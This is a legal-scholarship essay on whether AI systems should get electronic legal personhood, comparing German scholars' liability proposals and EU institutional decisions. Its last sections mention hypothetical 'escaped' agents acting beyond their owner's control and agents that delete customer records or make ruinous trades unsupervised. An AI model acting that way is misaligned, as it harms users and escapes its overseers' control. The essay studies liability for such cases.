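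Teubner proposes partial legal capacity for a program that deals with others as a distinct actor, like the coffee buyer. The program could conclude contracts as the wholesaler's representative, and the wholesaler would have to honour them. To qualify, it must make decisions under uncertainty. According to Forster and Rieder, this means that its developer can neither retrace a choice it made between two options nor predict the next one. If the program causes damage, its misbehaviour counts as a breach of duty and the company pays, even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. Unlike the Parliament's electronic person, Teubner's software agent would not owe the compensation itself. Teubner and Zech agree that the company should pay, but disagree about whether the law has to recognise the program as an actor to hold the company liable.

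Sometimes people and software work together so closely that separating their contributions would be arbitrary. Suppose a bank adviser and a program draft an investment plan together, each revising the other's work. Teubner would make this human-machine association the client's contractual partner and judge its conduct as a whole, so nobody would have to work out which of the two made the mistake. This would require new legislation and money, most likely from the bank, which Zech's test would identify anyway because it employs the adviser and runs the program.

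Teubner's risk pools are for networks in which nobody can identify the actor or the chain of causes. The law would draw a boundary around a "digital problem area" that suits collective risk management, and the pool would be liable for its unlawful conduct. This is close to Zech's accident insurance for networked systems. But Zech's insurance would pay even without unlawful conduct, so it would also protect people injured by a network in which everyone had followed the rules. He also sees no need to give the fund's members, human or digital, a new legal status.

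### Two designs for an electronic person

Kleiner (2021), in *Die elektronische Person*, goes further than Teubner and proposes a new kind of legal person. He assumes that nobody can predict every action of an advanced autonomous system, and he argues that existing law cannot fully deal with what such systems declare and do. His electronic person would be listed in a register, have a representative as a company does, and be liable itself. For its assets, he considers a payment by whoever registers it, a reserve that depends on its success, a guarantee from a human backer, and compulsory insurance for dangerous systems. Kleiner wants to make it possible to use autonomous systems in legal dealings, and he treats this aim as both the reason for the new status and its limit.

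His design meets the objections that Zech drew from company law in 2016, but not the objection about funding, because the payment, the guarantee and the premium all have to come from people or firms that the law could hold liable directly.

Linardatos (2021) also works out the structural characteristics of an electronic person in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, a study of how civil law attributes the actions of autonomous and networked systems. The publisher's summary presents it as a question whether it is time to grant electronic agents legal capacity, so Kleiner is the clearer example of a German lawyer who wants legislators to create an electronic person.

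### The objection from incentives

Gerhard Wagner, a faculty colleague of Zech, shares most of his reasoning. In *Robot Liability*, Wagner argues that the manufacturer of an autonomous fleet is what economists call the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, because it controls the one algorithm that steers every vehicle. It may even be the only party that can prevent them. An electronic person would shield manufacturers and users the way a company shields its shareholders, and so weaken their reasons to be careful, as in the mower example.

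Supporters answer that manufacturers and users could pay into a fund for each robot. Wagner thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient, but manufacturers and users would still owe nothing above the insured sum. He accepts that there may be good reasons for such a cap, but argues that legislators should then debate it openly and impose it directly, rather than hide it in the concept of an electronic person.

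Like Wagner, whom he cites, Zech wants strict liability to fall primarily on producers. Wagner considers fault liability sufficient for users as long as manufacturers sell closed systems that users cannot alter, but Zech would make professional operators strictly liable as well.

Wagner's opposition is also conditional. If users could build robots from separately sold hardware and software, or change their safety features, a victim would have to find out which component caused the accident. He thinks an electronic person could then be useful as a single point of contact. Its insurer would compensate the victim and would then have to pursue whoever was responsible. However, a direct claim against a compulsory insurer would also spare the victim that search, without making the robot a legal person.

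Auer asks whether liability could influence the software itself. A human representative who exceeds their authority may have to pay damages, which deters them. Auer sees no way for this threat to deter a program. A programmer could give the program money and design it to avoid losing any, but it would be simpler to program it not to make unauthorised deals. This argument is convincing for limits that someone can write down, such as a maximum price for coffee. Learned behaviour may require penalties in training, but such a penalty is only a number, so it works even if the system has no bank account.

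Auer concludes that partial legal capacity is neither necessary nor suitable. Teubner relies on theories that describe software agents as participants in social communication. Auer replies that being part of such a system does not make anything a legal person. Otherwise, she writes, ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would be legal persons too, and she would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats. She also disputes that unpredictability amounts to autonomy. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly, for instance by making contracts, while unpredictable outcomes also occur in construction and road traffic.

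Auer and Zech disagree on compensation. Auer considers it normal for many victims to bear their own losses, because private law generally requires a breach of duty before anyone has to pay. She therefore doesn't take a victim's lack of a claim as proof of a gap in the law, and she sees no need for special strict liability at present. Zech writes that the risks of new technologies are not among the general risks of life that people have to accept. Their disagreement shows that a lawyer can reject electronic personhood without accepting Zech's alternative.

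### Wendehorst on where the gaps are

In Forschung & Lehre, Wendehorst rejects the electronic person and questions how large the responsibility gap is. If a robot mower runs over a child's foot, she expects someone will usually be liable already, because nobody may use a dangerous and unpredictable machine near children's feet. Zech took a similar view of self-learning robots in 2016. Wendehorst sees the real difficulties in networks where the cause of damage is hard to find, in the legal treatment of updates, and in new kinds of harm such as privacy violations. An electronic person would address none of these directly. If a machine did need its own assets, she adds, it would make more sense to think of a new type of company, an "e-GmbH".

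Wendehorst takes Teubner's point about contracts more seriously. A bank that uses employees to check a customer's creditworthiness is liable for their mistakes. If it uses software from a recognised supplier and follows the instructions, the prevailing view is that it is not liable for the software's errors. Wendehorst thinks the better arguments favour also applying the rules on human helpers to highly autonomous machines.

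This is the most difficult case for Zech. The strict liability he proposes covers systems that control hardware, so it would not help the bank's customer. He would allow an analogy to human helpers, but only after the rules on tools have failed to produce a sensible result. They arguably have failed here, since the bank can reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with a program. Auer rejects the analogy because a digital helper cannot respond to the threat that its employer will reclaim the money. But the bank can respond by testing the program more thoroughly or keeping the clerk, and Zech cares about the bank's incentive to do so. The analogy also does not require a new legal person, because a legislature could provide that a firm answers for its software as it does for its staff.

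### Dignity and consciousness

Some critics reject the electronic person because of what machines are, regardless of how it would affect safety. Forster and Rieder trace this position to Immanuel Kant, who tied the status of a person to self-awareness and the freedom to act morally, and to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who tied legal personality to human beings and their free will. On Savigny's view, a robot cannot be a legal person because the humans who build and program it determine its decision-making powers.

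German lawyers also disagree about whether the constitution would permit an electronic person. Article 1 of the Basic Law protects human dignity, and some read it as reserving the status of a legal subject for humans. Others think it only forbids treating humans as objects. Forster and Rieder favor the second reading, pointing out that the Federal Constitutional Court grants fundamental rights even to foundations, which consist of assets and have no members. They conclude that legislators could create an electronic person within limits, but that the distinction between human and machine should remain.

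Unlike these objections, Zech's argument from incentives would mostly be answered if electronic persons were fully insured and their premiums rewarded safety. Insurance would not satisfy someone who thinks that only humans, and organisations of humans, should be legal subjects. A conscious robot would undermine the claim that machines lack the qualities needed for legal personhood, but if it had no money, its victim would still go uncompensated. Zech's theory of liability therefore does not depend on whether machines can be conscious. Auer uses both kinds of argument, since she also insists that only humans have dignity. So does Wendehorst, who fears that treating machines like people would encourage ethically dubious confusion.

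More than 150 European experts in robotics, law and other fields also combined them in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. The signatories considered three models for a robot's legal status. A robot with a status like a human being's could claim rights to dignity, pay or citizenship, which they thought incompatible with human rights. The status of a company presupposes humans who represent and direct it, and a trust needs a human trustee. Zech had made much the same point about companies two years earlier.

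The signatories also accused the Parliament of overestimating robots under the influence of science fiction. This accusation is less convincing now, because AI systems do far more on their own than they did in 2018. Zech, who accepts that learning systems are unpredictable, never relied on this argument.

### How the European institutions turned away

In 2019 a European Commission expert group on liability and new technologies concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes. They gave the example of a self-driving car that is itself liable. Its legal personality would be a mere formality if someone gave it enough money or insurance to match existing levels of compensation, and if the money fell short, victims would try to sue whoever benefits from the car. The experts thought that even harm from fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to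 risks for which existing persons are responsible. Where it cannot, they preferred new rules for existing persons. They left open how company law should develop.

The Parliament followed in its resolution of October 2020, stating that AI systems do not need legal personality because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, it wanted liability to fall on the people who create, maintain or control the risk, which is close to Zech's own test.

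The EU might have struggled to create an electronic person in any case. Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, notes that the member states decide who counts as a person in their legal systems, and that the Commission never endorsed the 2017 idea. An EU regulation did create the European Company (SE), which has legal personality throughout the Union, but that regulation needed the agreement of every member state.

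Novelli draws on Zech's work to defend legal personality for some AI systems. He cites Zech's warning that strict liability for the visible operator can make more distant contributors careless, and adds that strict liability may discourage producers from innovating. He therefore suggests that an AI system with separate assets could, in some circumstances, distribute the costs of accidents better. But as in the cyclist's case, making the robot liable would not make a supplier of faulty data any easier to find. To protect innovation, Zech relies on clear rules and capped damages.

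### New arguments for an electronic person

The institutions' rejection has not ended the academic debate. Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, examines which grounds of legal culture, moral values and practical usefulness could justify recognising an AI system as a legal subject. Her question is more open than Kleiner's because she asks whether and under what conditions such a status is possible. She suspects that the truth lies between the hopes and fears surrounding it. For a hypothetical version, she considers limiting the status to autonomous systems that deal directly with outsiders, with a register, human representation and assets for liability.

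Kleiner examines several practical grounds for electronic personhood, including that a single status could replace a patchwork of solutions. This is a fair challenge to Zech, whose three stages do not settle who is party to a contract. But a general status also raises many new questions, and Kleiner has to consider whether an electronic person can hold shares, own copyright, pay tax or commit a crime.

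In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) defends limited legal personality as a precaution. He argues that holding developers or operators liable works as long as they have real control, even indirectly. Once systems pursue their own goals, adapt and behave strategically, he thinks developers and operators are responsible only formally. Nobody can be sure whether such systems are conscious, either. Granting them a status they do not need would cost money and create complications, but wrongly withholding it could permit suffering or leave dangerous systems without adequate governance. Since the second mistake may be irreversible, he wants to build suitable institutions now.

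In Brensing's model, the AI system acts through an operating company with a defined purpose, which sits under a holding company. The human who controls the holding company keeps formal liability, a veto and the power to shut the system down. Brensing offers this as an answer to critics who fear that legal personality would become a liability shield. Courts could also disregard the separation between the company and its owners if someone misused the structure to avoid legal obligations. A pilot with EU limited companies is in development.

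The safeguards weaken the case for the new structure. If the human can actually veto decisions and switch the system off, that person controls the risk in Zech's sense and can be liable under ordinary rules. If the human has these powers only on paper, the safeguards offer no real protection. Courts disregard the separation of companies only in exceptional cases, so a victim would often do better under strict liability. The argument from consciousness does not help much, because a company that pays accident victims does nothing to protect a machine from suffering. Brensing himself separates moral status from legal capacity.

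### Agents that work unsupervised

Brensing's doubt about control deserves an answer because AI agents now work for many hours without anyone checking each step. Zech concedes that liability rules fail if the liable person cannot influence the risk. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals, writes its own tools and instructs other agents may cause harm that its user did not foresee and could not have stopped in time.

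Zech's best reply is that control does not have to exist at the moment of the accident. Suppose the courier company lets an AI agent direct its delivery robots overnight. A human supervisor would cost €200 a night and reduce the expected cost of injuries from €350 to €50. If the company has to pay for every injury, it will hire the supervisor, because doing so lowers its total expected cost from €350 to €250. The company cannot predict the agent's decisions, but it chooses whether anyone watches the agent, how many robots the agent may direct and when the agent has to stop. These earlier choices matter more the longer an agent runs unsupervised.

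Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, a dog's keeper is strictly liable for the harm the dog does, even though it acts on its own. Forster and Rieder report that Zech considered applying this rule to AI by analogy but decided against it, partly because private users have too little control over such systems.

That reservation points to the best argument for electronic personhood. A private user might download a freely available model, connect it to tools from several firms and leave it running. Zech would exempt the user as a consumer, and the model's developer may have had no influence on how the user combined the parts. This resembles the situation in which Wagner would accept an electronic person. Brensing also mentions "orphan" agents, whose owner has disappeared, and "escaped" ones that act beyond their owner's control. If an orphan agent had its own registered assets, a victim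 could still collect from them.

But someone would have to register and fund the agent before its owner disappeared, and a legislature that can enforce registration and funding can also enforce compulsory insurance. An agent that nobody registered would have no assets under either system. For the private user, the simpler solution is to narrow Zech's exemption, so that people who assemble or substantially alter an agent count as its producers.

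The gap is larger for agents that operate only on computers. If such an agent deletes a customer's records or makes a ruinous trade, Zech's strict liability does not apply, because the agent controls no hardware. Section 823(1) does not cover purely financial losses either, so a victim without a contract may have no claim. Legislators could extend strict liability to these agents, but they would have to decide which financial losses to include, since a single faulty trade can affect thousands of people.
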